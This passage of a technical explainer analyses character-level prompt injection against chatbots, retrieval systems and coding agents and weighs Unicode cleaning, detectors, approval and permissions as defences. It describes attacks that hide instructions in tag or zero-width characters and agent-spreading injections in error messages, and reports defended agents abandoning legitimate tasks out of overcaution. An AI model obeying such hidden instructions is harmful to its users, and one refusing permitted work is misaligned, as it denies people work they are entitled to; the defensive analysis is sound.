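Coding agents have more context than a single description, and they can run tests and correct mistakes. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) rewrote the code in real projects without changing what it does, then asked agents to fix known problems. The agents fixed fewer problems than with the original code in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, model and benchmark. The rewrites weren't specifically character-level, so the result shows only that agents are sensitive to the code's form.

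An attacker gains little from this kind of damage. The edits make mistakes more likely but don't let the attacker choose them, and the project's tests may catch them. To get a particular script or package into someone's code, the attacker still needs an instruction that the agent can read.

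## What removing or normalising characters repairs and breaks

Software that can find a run of tag characters can also delete it before a model reads the file. This cleaning removes or rewrites certain characters wherever they occur, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. But it can also damage ordinary text, because nearly all of these characters have legitimate uses.

| Cleaning step | What it reverses | What it leaves |
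|---|---|---|
| Delete tags and stray variation selectors | Messages in tags or selectors, invisible suffixes | Zero-width binary, all visible changes |
| Remove zero-width characters that serve no purpose | Split words, zero-width binary | Reversed letters, homoglyphs |
| Apply compatibility normalisation (NFKC) | Full-width, circled and mathematical letters | Invisible characters, Cyrillic and Greek lookalikes |
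| Map homoglyphs to ordinary letters | Lookalikes in the mapping table | Lookalikes missing from the table, misspellings |
| Correct spelling | Some typos and digits used as letters | Synonyms, instructions in plain language |

### Tags and variation selectors

Tags are the easiest characters to remove because they have only one common use, in the flags of England, Scotland and Wales. The Scottish flag is a black flag emoji followed by five tags that spell "gbsct" and a closing tag. Deleting every tag turns it into a plain black flag. To preserve the three flags, a filter should keep only their exact sequences, because keeping all tags after a black flag would let an attacker hide a message there.

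Variation selectors need a similar check. According to a Unicode Consortium working document, most of the 256 selectors have no visible effect in almost all contexts. The exceptions include one that turns a plain heart into a red emoji and others that choose between forms of a Chinese character, which can matter in Japanese names.

A filter that allows only one variation selector in a row would cut an 800-selector jailbreak suffix to a single selector. It wouldn't stop a short message, because an attacker could put each of the twelve selectors that encode "Reply VIOLET" after a different visible letter. A safer filter keeps a selector only if Unicode lists it as a valid combination with the character before it.

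### Zero-width characters and direction controls

Two zero-width characters, the joiner (U+200D) and the non-joiner (U+200C), control whether neighbouring letters connect. A chat assistant that deletes them can misread an honest question. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) gives a Persian example in which six letters mean "names", but adding a non-joiner after the fourth changes the meaning to "a letter". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is wrong without its non-joiner, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka looks unacceptable without its joiner. Many emoji also depend on joiners. The woman astronaut emoji is encoded as a woman, a joiner and a rocket, so deleting the joiner leaves a woman next to a rocket.

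The Consortium advises software that accepts joiners in identifiers, such as variable names, to allow them only in certain positions. A non-joiner may stand between two letters that would otherwise connect. Either character may also follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel in Indic scripts. A chat filter could use the same rule, with an exception for known emoji. If an English sentence contained "Reply VIOLET" encoded in binary as 96 zero-width characters, the filter would remove all of them, because Latin letters meet neither condition. The rule is less effective in Tamil, where most of the joiners it allows make no visible difference.

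In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves also warns against deleting every zero-width character. He recommends removing the tag block and targeting the specific patterns used in hidden encodings, but tested neither measure. Targeting known patterns protects ordinary text, but an attacker could easily get around it by writing the same binary message with two other invisible characters.

Direction controls are harder to undo by deletion. If a filter deletes the right-to-left override from stored text that displays as VIOLET, the letters TELOIV remain. This helps a human reviewer, who now sees what is stored, but a detector still receives a reversed word. To recover VIOLET, the software has to put the letters in display order before deleting the control. The Consortium's method for comparing lookalike strings begins with this reordering.

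### Compatibility normalisation

Normalization Form KC (NFKC) replaces many variant characters with their ordinary equivalents. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) lists full-width and circled characters, font variants, superscripts, fractions and ligatures among them. NFKC therefore restores ordinary letters from many of the styled alphabets that Daniel and Pal collected, including the hollow and circled letters in which chatbots leaked their system prompts. It doesn't change regional indicator letters, remove accents or turn upside-down letters the right way up.

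NFKC leaves basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation unchanged, but it can change the meaning of other text. For example, 10⁹ becomes 109, and 3¼ becomes 31/4, or 7.75. The Unicode Consortium warns that developers must not apply NFKC "blindly" to arbitrary text. A milder form, NFC, only unifies different encodings of the same character, such as é stored as one code point or as e plus an accent. It preserves exponents and fractions but also leaves styled letters unchanged.

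### Homoglyphs

NFKC does not convert Cyrillic а to Latin a because they are different letters, not variants of the same letter. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters to help catch such lookalikes. Software uses the list to convert two strings into "skeletons" and checks whether the skeletons match.

Skeletons are unsuitable as cleaned text. In one of the Consortium's examples, the digit in "A1" becomes a lowercase L, so converting an invoice would replace every 1 with a letter. The Consortium states that skeletons aren't meant for display and can change between versions of Unicode.

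A developer can instead write a shorter table that changes only foreign letters, but such a table will have gaps. *Occluded Oculus* (Dilworth, 2026) cites a finding by Cooper and colleagues that no available tool converted every homoglyph into the Latin letter it resembled. The paper mentions text recognition on an image of the page as an alternative. This method uses the letters' shapes instead of a table, but it is slower and can misread some letters.

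### Misspellings

Spelling correction goes furthest beyond cleaning because it has to guess what the writer meant. It can turn "ignroe" back into "ignore". Digits used as letters are harder to correct, because one digit can stand for more than one letter and a string such as H3110 may be a part number.

The correct spelling also depends on the writer. Dilworth notes that most spell-checkers treat British spellings as mistakes unless the user selects the right dictionary. Code may even require a misspelling. The standard name of the web header that identifies the previous page is "Referer", and a program that looks for "Referrer" won't find it. A language model that corrects the text also receives the attacker's instruction and could follow it.

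### Recovery measured on AI-text detectors

The most detailed measurements of cleaning come from research on detecting machine-written text rather than prompt injection. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors on English text. They altered both the human-written and machine-written text, then cleaned it by removing zero-width characters, mapping homoglyphs with a table of 47 pairs and applying NFKC.

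Cleaning restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters byte for byte. The remaining 3% differed only because NFKC normalisation had changed characters in the original text. One detector, which measures how predictable the wording is, flagged 98.5% of the altered human documents as machine-written before cleaning and 1.0% after, the rate the researchers had set for unaltered human text. After cleaning, all nine detectors caught as much machine-written text as they had before the attack.

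Cleaning exactly restored only 31% of the documents with homoglyphs, mainly because the replacement table lacked the Cyrillic capital І, which looks like the English word "I". The detectors still recovered 86% to 104% of their original detection rate because they can tolerate a few wrong letters. Those errors would still break a program or make a password unusable.

Shill and Nandi also tried 1,861 pairs from the Consortium's full list. They counted how many of 2,160 unaltered documents each table changed in two public collections:

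| Collection | Pairs in table | Homoglyphs reversed | Unaltered documents changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | 47 | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| RAID | 1,861 | 99.9% | 15.3% |
| DetectRL | 47 | 61.8% | 0.8% |
| DetectRL | 1,861 | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Whether the larger table is worse than the short one depends on the collection, although the paper concludes that it is. On RAID, the larger table changed more than five times as many unaltered documents and reversed hardly any additional homoglyphs. On DetectRL, it reversed many more homoglyphs but also changed 27 more unaltered documents. The short table did well on RAID because the researchers had built it to cover that collection's substitutions, whereas real attackers can choose characters that a defender's table lacks.

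The full list also caused false accusations against unaltered human text in four of the nine detectors, while the short table caused none. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the full-list version apparently also collapsed repeated spaces. With that step added, the short table caused false accusations in one detector.

These results show that software can undo the character changes. They don't show that cleaning stops prompt injection, because the inserted characters only disrupted the text and carried no hidden instruction. The documents were all in English, so the test couldn't reveal damage to Persian or Hindi. The damage figures count documents with any change at all, including changes too small to affect the meaning.

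GPT-5.2's results in *Reverse CAPTCHA* offer indirect evidence about actual injection. OpenAI's software probably removes Unicode tag characters. If so, this nearly eliminated the attack that uses them but left the zero-width binary attack working. Filters therefore have to cover every invisible encoding that the model can decode.

Even perfect cleaning can only return a detector to its performance on unaltered text, which was already poor for some of the detectors in Hackett's test. In Shill and Nandi's task, replacing about a fifth of the words with synonyms cut one leading detector's catch rate from 74% to 30%. Cleaning couldn't reverse that drop because every character was ordinary.

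### Names and multilingual search

In a retrieval system, a homoglyph table can damage honest documents the same way an attacker would. Shill and Nandi's table turns every letter of Сара, the Russian spelling of Sarah, into a Latin one, producing "Capa". If the system cleans only the documents, a Russian user who searches for Сара won't find those that contain the name. If it cleans the questions too, the search works again but may also return articles about the photographer Robert Capa. The table turns Москва (Moscow) into a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters, which could make an embedding search less accurate.

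Mapping letters only in words that mix scripts limits the damage. This repairs "pаypal" when it contains one Cyrillic а and leaves Сара unchanged. It misses words written entirely in lookalikes, such as the Consortium's example "ѕсоре", which looks like English but is all Cyrillic. It can also damage legitimate words that mix scripts, including technical names that combine an English abbreviation with a Russian word.

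Normalisation can also improve search. Japanese katakana has full-width and half-width forms, and NFKC makes them match. The Unicode Consortium's FAQ suggests NFKC for this sort of loose matching. An operator can apply it to a separate copy of the text used only for search. A lost exponent in that copy might cause a poor match, but it won't reach the model's answer.

### Code that depends on one character

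A coding agent needs the exact contents of a file, because one changed character can change a program. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024) describes a loop that should fill a rectangular table with zeros. One variable is a Cyrillic і that looks like the Latin i used elsewhere, so the program fills only a diagonal. If homoglyph mapping replaces the Cyrillic letter before an agent reads the file, the agent's copy no longer contains the bug, and the agent can't explain why the real program fails.

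In another example, a program has two counters whose names look identical but encode é differently. One counts the lines in a single document and the other counts all the lines printed. Normalising the names merges the counters, so the program reports twice the correct number of lines for each document and a total of zero. Even NFC, a mild form of normalisation, causes this error.

The Consortium also says that programming languages shouldn't silently normalise string literals, the pieces of text that a program stores or displays. Test data shows why. Suppose a developer tests a cleaning function named "clean" with this line, in which [U+200B] stands for an actual zero-width space:

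`assert clean("VI[U+200B]OLET") == "VIOLET"`

If a coding tool deletes the zero-width space and the agent saves the file, the line becomes:

`assert clean("VIOLET") == "VIOLET"`

The test now passes even if the function does nothing. Collapsing repeated spaces, which helped the AI-text detectors, can break a Python program because Python uses indentation to group lines of code.

For source code, warnings are safer than automatic changes. The Consortium recommends that editors let users display invisible characters, and that programming tools warn when two different names look alike. It advises against highlighting every letter that resembles a Latin one, because people who write in other scripts would get so many false alarms that they would turn the feature off. It also opposes banning direction controls, which Hebrew and Arabic text may need, and instead recommends tools that remove misplaced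 controls and insert the correct ones.

A coding tool could treat files differently according to their purpose. It could leave source code unchanged and warn about unexpected characters, but refuse to load a rules file that contains a run of invisible tag characters. Showing the agent a visible code for each invisible character would preserve more information than deleting the characters, but a model might still decode a long message written in those codes.

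### Where and in what order to clean

Cleaning text in the wrong place can help an attacker. Two harmless test texts serve as examples. The first is "ignore the line above" with a zero-width space inside "ignore", and the second is an ordinary sentence with "Reply VIOLET" hidden in Unicode tag characters.

| What receives the cleaned text | "Ignore the line above", split | "Reply VIOLET", hidden |
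|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The detector may miss it, and the model can probably read it | The detector may miss it, and some models can read it |
| Only the detector | The detector can check the plain instruction | The detector finds nothing, but the model receives the message |
| Only the model | The detector may miss it, and the model receives the plain instruction | The message never reaches the model |
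| Both | The detector and the model receive the plain instruction | The message reaches neither |

The detector and the model should therefore receive the same cleaned text.

Even then, cleaning a disguised instruction doesn't always reduce the attacker's success, because it makes the instruction clearer to the model as well as to the detector. In the earlier invented example, the model followed the instructions in 10% of delivered pages whether the text was plain or altered, so cleaning would not have reduced the attacker's success rate on delivered pages. Deleting a message written entirely in invisible characters doesn't have this drawback, because no instruction remains.

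The order of the steps also matters. NFKC turns the long s in old books (ſ) into an ordinary s, but the confusables list maps it to f, which it resembles. Applying NFKC first therefore turns "Congreſs" into "Congress", while applying the list first produces "Congrefs". In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo advises developers to account for such conflicts.

Shill and Nandi mapped homoglyphs before they applied NFKC, which leaves another gap. A mathematical bold omicron isn't among their 47 pairs, so the mapping step doesn't change it. NFKC then turns it into an ordinary Greek omicron, which is among the pairs, but the mapping step has already run. Running NFKC first avoids both problems, though it still turns 10⁹ into 109.

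Cleaning also has to follow any step that can produce new characters. Reddit's page source contains escape codes in place of invisible characters, so a filter that runs before another program decodes them will miss them. The same applies to text extracted from files and to the results of an agent's tools. Cleaned passages can also need normalising again after the software joins them, because two normalised strings don't always form a normalised string. This happens, for example, when one passage ends in e and the next begins with a separate accent.

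## What attackers gain and how many errors defenders can afford

The acceptable error rate depends on how much an attacker gains from a successful attack, how often they can try, and how disruptive it is to block a harmless task. An attack that works 1% of the time may be worthwhile in a file that thousands of agents load, even if it would be useless against one person's assistant.

### The attacker's expected gain

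A simple model of the attacker's side is

expected gain = V × P − C

Here V is the value of a success, P is the probability of at least one success, and C is the total cost of trying. If each of k tries has the same chance p, and no try affects another, then

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of at least one success in ten tries and an 87% chance in 200. A program can rewrite a prompt in homoglyphs or tags almost for free, so the cost C of a fixed transformation is close to zero and the attacker's main problem is raising p. Invisible suffixes found by search cost far more.

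But the tries are rarely independent. If a company's software deletes tag characters before the model runs, p is zero for every message written in them, so 200 tries would all fail for the same reason.

Targets also differ in difficulty, as the requests did in the chat tests with random character changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. The attacker succeeded on 9.26% of all tries. If every try had the same chance of success, a scenario would survive all 200 with a probability of about four in a billion, yet nine of the 40 survived. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, 0.3% of tries succeeded. The same calculation gives at least one success in about 18 scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only seven.

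An attacker who learns why an attempt failed can improve the next one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that a program kept revising in response to the agent's behaviour. Counting only the most successful attack of each type against each defence, the average success rate on a small Qwen model was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for revised ones. Some of that gap may come from the choice of test cases, since the team ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the revised ones on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases.

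*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested injections from real websites against browser agents. Some worked on only a few percent of tasks when replayed unchanged, but after a program revised the injections using the agents' responses, they succeeded 78.79% of the time on average. The program could reset the agent after each failure and learn which parts of its goal it had missed. A website owner would not normally know this much about a visitor's agent, but many agents are sold publicly, so an attacker can practise on one before planting an injection.

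### Tries and victims in each setting

| | Chat assistant | Retrieval system | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a success | A forbidden answer | A false answer or leaked documents | Stolen keys or altered software |
| Feedback | The full reply, every time | Little, unless the attacker can also ask questions | Little from the victim, but the attacker can practise on a copy |
| Number of tries | Many, until the operator blocks the account | One for each question that retrieves the text | One for each session that loads the file |
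| Victims per text | Usually none besides the operator | Everyone whose question retrieves it | Everyone who uses the repository or a copy |

For a planted text, the number of victims often matters more than the chance of at least one. If n systems read the text and each obeys with probability p, the expected number of victims is n × p. With a thousand systems and a probability of 1%, that is ten victims on average. This average holds even if the outcomes aren't independent, but the actual number can then vary widely. If all thousand systems run the same product with the same settings, nearly all may be vulnerable or nearly all may be safe.

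Anthropic gives the example of one email, sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every agent that summarises it. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* that a single poisoned document in a retrieval system can affect every user whose question retrieves it.

Coding agents can spread an attack themselves. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied services whose error messages contain instructions. One developer controls the service, and another developer's agent reads the message while trying to fix a failing test. In one experiment, the message contained instructions to report the computer's network address and then write a new test that included a copy of the instructions. With each of three models, these copies carried the attack through five agents in a row. The team stopped at five, so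 how much further the attack would spread is unknown.

The same team had one malicious service answer ten agents belonging to different developers. On average, 85% to 99% of the agents carried out the attack, depending on the model. Each agent received a different attack, so these figures average over ten attacks and don't measure how many agents a single text would compromise.

An attacker may also benefit just by causing damage. One of the ten attacks was an instruction for agents to keep repeating a failed test. When it succeeded with a target of 100 repetitions, average use rose from about 6,000 tokens per task to 12 million, which the victim would have to pay for.

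### Results in the companies' system cards

AI companies describe the safety tests of new models in documents called system cards. The injection tests cover many kinds of attacks, and the cards don't list separate rates for character-level ones, but the results are the best available evidence on how p varies between environments.

Gray Swan also runs a benchmark of 1,804 injections from public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Fable 5.1, the attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one try, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15, according to Anthropic. For Claude Opus 5 the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The most robust model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, where the attacker's chance of success with 15 tries was 9.2%. For most others it was between 24% and 53%.

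The environment made a large difference, and so did the attacker:

| Environment for Fable 5.1 | Attacker | Tries | Share broken at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tools | Collected attacks | 15 | 0.0% |
| Coding | Collected attacks | 15 | 0.3% |
| Controlling a computer's screen | Collected attacks | 15 | 4.1% |
| Coding | Trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 78% (31 of 40) |
| Coding, with injection probes | Trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 45% (18 of 40) |

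Attacks on the coding agent succeeded 0.3% of the time in one test and 78% in the other because the tests used different attacks. The 0.3% is for attacks collected from competitions against other models. The 78% is for a trained attacker that had practised on the 40 test scenarios with earlier Claude models and had many more tries. Anthropic calls this second test deliberately permissive, since a real attacker rarely knows the exact task and risks discovery with every attempt. The success rate is closer to 0.3% for an attacker who plants one rules file and waits, and closer to 78% for one who has copied the victim's setup and practised on it.

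The probes in the last row are detectors that check a tool's results before the model acts on them. They reduced the share of successful attempts from 9.26% to 2.05%, a drop of almost four fifths, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell by less than half. Such probes therefore protect better against a single planted text than against an attacker who can keep trying.

Attack success rates also depend on what a benchmark contains. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the attack success rate against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark as 2.0% after 15 tries. The later card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

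For browser agents, The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios, which is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2% on similar scenarios. The rate has fallen sharply within a year. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results from April 2026, gives 80.41% for the older Opus 4.6 in a browser without safeguards and 7.43% with them. When Opus 4.6 controlled a computer's screen, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time, and VentureBeat reported a success rate of 78.6% within 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards.

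Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate for injections typed into a chat and higher rates for attacks that arrived through tools and outside content.

### When blocking costs less than allowing

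A defender who blocks a harmless text pays the cost of a false alarm, C_fp. One who lets an attack through pays the cost of a miss, C_miss. If q is the probability that a text is an attack, given all the evidence, then blocking costs (1 − q) × C_fp on average and allowing costs q × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when

q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_miss)

If a missed attack and a false alarm do equal harm, the defender should block only texts that are more likely than not to be attacks. If a missed attack does 99 times as much harm, the defender should block any text with more than a 1% chance of being an attack.

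A detector's accuracy doesn't give q directly, because q also depends on how common attacks are. In this invented example, one text in 10,000 is malicious, and the detector catches 95% of malicious texts and flags 1% of harmless ones:

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All texts | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

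Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, so a flagged text has a 0.94% chance of being an attack. Blocking it still makes sense if missing an attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Unusual characters can be much stronger evidence of an attack. Suppose 40 of the 100 malicious texts contain a long run of tag characters, and so does one harmless text, perhaps a test file for a security scanner. A rule that flags such runs would raise 41 alarms, 98% of them real. It would miss the other 60 attacks, but a defender could block everything it flagged with almost no disruption to honest users.

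Most alarms in real use are false too. For *BrowseSafe++*, Chen and colleagues collected about 1.15 million web pages that a working browser agent's classifier had flagged or that matched a list of typical phrases. After removing duplicates, they had three large models vote on each page and found real injections on 5.3% of them. The share among all web pages must be far lower, because these pages had already raised suspicion. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 of the pages. Even if every confirmed injection was among those, only about 11% of the classifier's flags would be correct by the models' votes.

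### How false alarms add up over a task

The number of checks per task differs greatly between applications. In a second invented example, the detector flags 0.5% of harmless texts each time it runs, and its errors are independent:

| Task | Checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One chat turn | 1 | 0.5% |
| An answer from five retrieved passages | 5 | 2.5% |
| An agent task with 200 steps | 200 | 63% |

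A detector that rarely raises false alarms in chat would interrupt most long agent tasks. To lower the agent's interruption rate from 63% to the retrieval system's 2.5%, the detector could flag only about one in 8,000 harmless texts.

False alarms tend to cluster. An agent may open the same file twenty times and get the same result each time, and a project about computer security will set off a detector more often than a cooking site. At the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer tasks have any false alarms, but some have many. A developer whose project keeps triggering the detector may turn the detector off.

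### Measured false positive rates

Published rates for harmless material vary by more than a factor of twenty:

| Application | Harmless material | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Ordinary requests, HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 1.6% |
| Retrieval chatbot | Test questions and documents, defence by Ahmed and colleagues | 4.8% |
| Browser agent | Web pages, specialised detector by Chen and colleagues | 1.4–7.4% |
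| Browser agent | Web pages, GPT-6 Astra as detector | 13.8–15.1% |
| Coding agent | Rules files, five detectors tested by Wang and colleagues | 3–34% |

The studies used different material and definitions of an attack, so the rows can't be used to rank the applications. The high rates for rules files also matter less than they seem, because an agent usually loads such a file only once per session.

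Ahmed and colleagues combined three defences for retrieval chatbots. One screens the user's question, another labels retrieved text as less trustworthy than the operator's rules, and the last checks the answer. Together they lowered the average attack success rate on three older models from 71.4% to 11.3%. Their false positive rate was 4.8%, so someone who asks ten harmless questions has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. That many false alarms may be unacceptable for a shop's help desk, where a wrong answer about opening hours does little harm. A chatbot with access to medical or legal files could justify them more easily.

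The web-page results show how differently detectors balance the two errors. These are the rates for pages in HTML, the web's standard format. The miss rates follow from the accuracy and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues report:

| Detector | Harmless pages flagged | Injections missed |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained for the task | 1.4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.0% | about 20% |
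| GPT-6 Astra | 14.3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.3% | 1% |

Apart from BrowseSafe-Guard, these are general-purpose models that the team asked to classify each page. Sonnet 5 suits a defender for whom a miss is disastrous, and Opus 5.5 suits one who can't tolerate interruptions. BrowseSafe-Guard seems to suit both, but it was trained on thousands of pages from the same collection, so it may do worse on other kinds of pages. Even with its 1.4% false-alarm rate, an agent that reads 20 harmless pages would have about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 95% with GPT-6 Astra, again assuming independent errors.

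The harmless pages were copies of the attacked pages without the injection, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the subject or layout. This also means the rates apply to the kinds of page that attract injections and may differ on the rest of the web.

### What a strict policy does to useful work

No comparable measurement exists for the individual steps of a coding agent, but CARI measures something similar by counting how many legitimate tasks an agent still completes under a defence. The attacks used ordinary visible text, so the results show how caution in general affects legitimate tasks, not how caution about character-level attacks does.

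Without defences, the ten attacks succeeded in 94.8% of 3,000 trials with five models in a simple research agent. With the original wording, they succeeded 61.3% of the time on OpenAI's Codex and 58.7% on Claude Code. Success depended heavily on where the text appeared. Fu and colleagues tested three of the attacks with identical wording in three places. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time in a project document, 57.8% in a log file and 97.8% in an error message returned in response to the agent's own request. A defender therefore needs to know where a text came from as well as what it contains.

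The team then tried two additions to the agent's instructions. One was a general warning that error messages and test results may be unsafe. The other was a strict policy that restricted specific actions, such as reading secrets, sending data out and changing permissions. To measure how much these additions hindered legitimate work, the team paired every attack with a legitimate task that needed the same or a similar action.

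| Model and defence | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strict policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, strict policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The warning gave Sonnet almost no protection. The strict policy stopped most attacks on both models, but under it GPT-5.4-mini completed only about one in five legitimate tasks.

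Compared with the warning, the strict policy prevents another 89 successes per 100 attacks on Sonnet and loses 39 of every 100 legitimate tasks. Under the cost model, when one task in 10,000 contains an attack, the policy is worthwhile only if a successful attack does at least 4,400 times as much harm as a lost task. For GPT-5.4-mini, the ratio is about 12,400. These ratios are too high for everyday programming, because all the legitimate tasks in the test involved sensitive actions, and a policy on secrets and permissions would rarely interfere with work such as correcting a page layout.

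The strict policy stopped every attempt at one attack, the endlessly repeated test, with both models, and both still completed all the matching legitimate tasks. An instruction to repeat a failing test many times is distinctive, much like a long run of tag characters. A command to read a password file is harder to classify because it can be an attack or what the user wants.

Training a model to resist injections can also make it too cautious. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password on its own. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and finishes the job. The defended model stops and asks the user for the code, apparently because training made it distrust any guidance in a tool's output. A detector's false positive rate wouldn't include this failure, because nothing was flagged.

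Some of that loss is avoidable. Dhouib and colleagues trained a Gemma model to behave the same way with and without an injection in its input. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated office and banking tasks, attack success fell from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by only one percentage point. An earlier training method, SecAlign++, gave similar protection but reduced task completion by seven points. The comparison used attacks fixed in advance, so an attacker who can revise them might do better against both methods.

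### Approval, permissions and reversibility

Changing what an agent is able to do can help more than improving the detector, because it changes the cost of an error. Suppose, with invented prices, that stopping a harmless task costs $10:

- If a miss leads to a bad edit that costs $50 to undo, the defender should block when the probability of an attack exceeds 17%.
- If a miss sends out a secret key and costs $10,000, the threshold is 0.1%.
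- If the agent asks a person instead of stopping, and the interruption costs ten cents, asking is worthwhile above 0.001%.

When the detector in the first example raises an alarm, the chance of an attack is 0.94%. That is high enough to justify blocking the agent from sending data out, but too low to justify blocking it from editing a file on a separate branch.

The third threshold assumes that the person always recognises an attack. With more than 100 false alarms for every real attack, people are likely to start approving requests out of habit. If they approve nine in ten malicious requests, asking them prevents only a tenth of the damage, and the threshold for interrupting them rises tenfold. An operator who asks less often may therefore get better protection from each request.

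Operators can decide when an agent should ask for approval based on whether a step can be undone. If only five of an agent's 200 steps do something permanent, such as sending a message or publishing a package, the operator can apply the strict check to just those five. At 0.5% false positives per check, the chance of at least one false alarm falls from 63% to 2.5%. The other steps still need a record and a way to undo them. Focusing the checks on actions also fits the evidence that it is much easier to make agents say something than do something.

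Permissions act earlier, by limiting what the agent can do. An agent without network access can't send a key to an attacker, whatever instructions are hidden in the text it reads, so the operator can tolerate more missed attacks. But the agent also can't download a package the user needs. Fu and colleagues suggest a finer, untested rule that would limit each source to the things it is entitled to control. A backend service could report its own errors, but a command to change permissions on the developer's computer would need separate approval if it came from the service rather than the developer.

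Claude Code now combines some of these measures by default. According to Anthropic, its auto mode checks incoming text for injections and separately blocks potentially dangerous actions. The second check is based on the action itself, so it depends less on how the attacker wrote the instruction.

But a command can also contain deceptive characters. If an agent asks permission to send a file to a web address in which a Cyrillic letter replaces a similar-looking Latin one, the person may mistake it for the company's own site and approve. The approval screen should mark such letters and show invisible characters as visible codes. This changes only what the person sees, so it can't damage the code, whereas cleaning the files an agent works on can.
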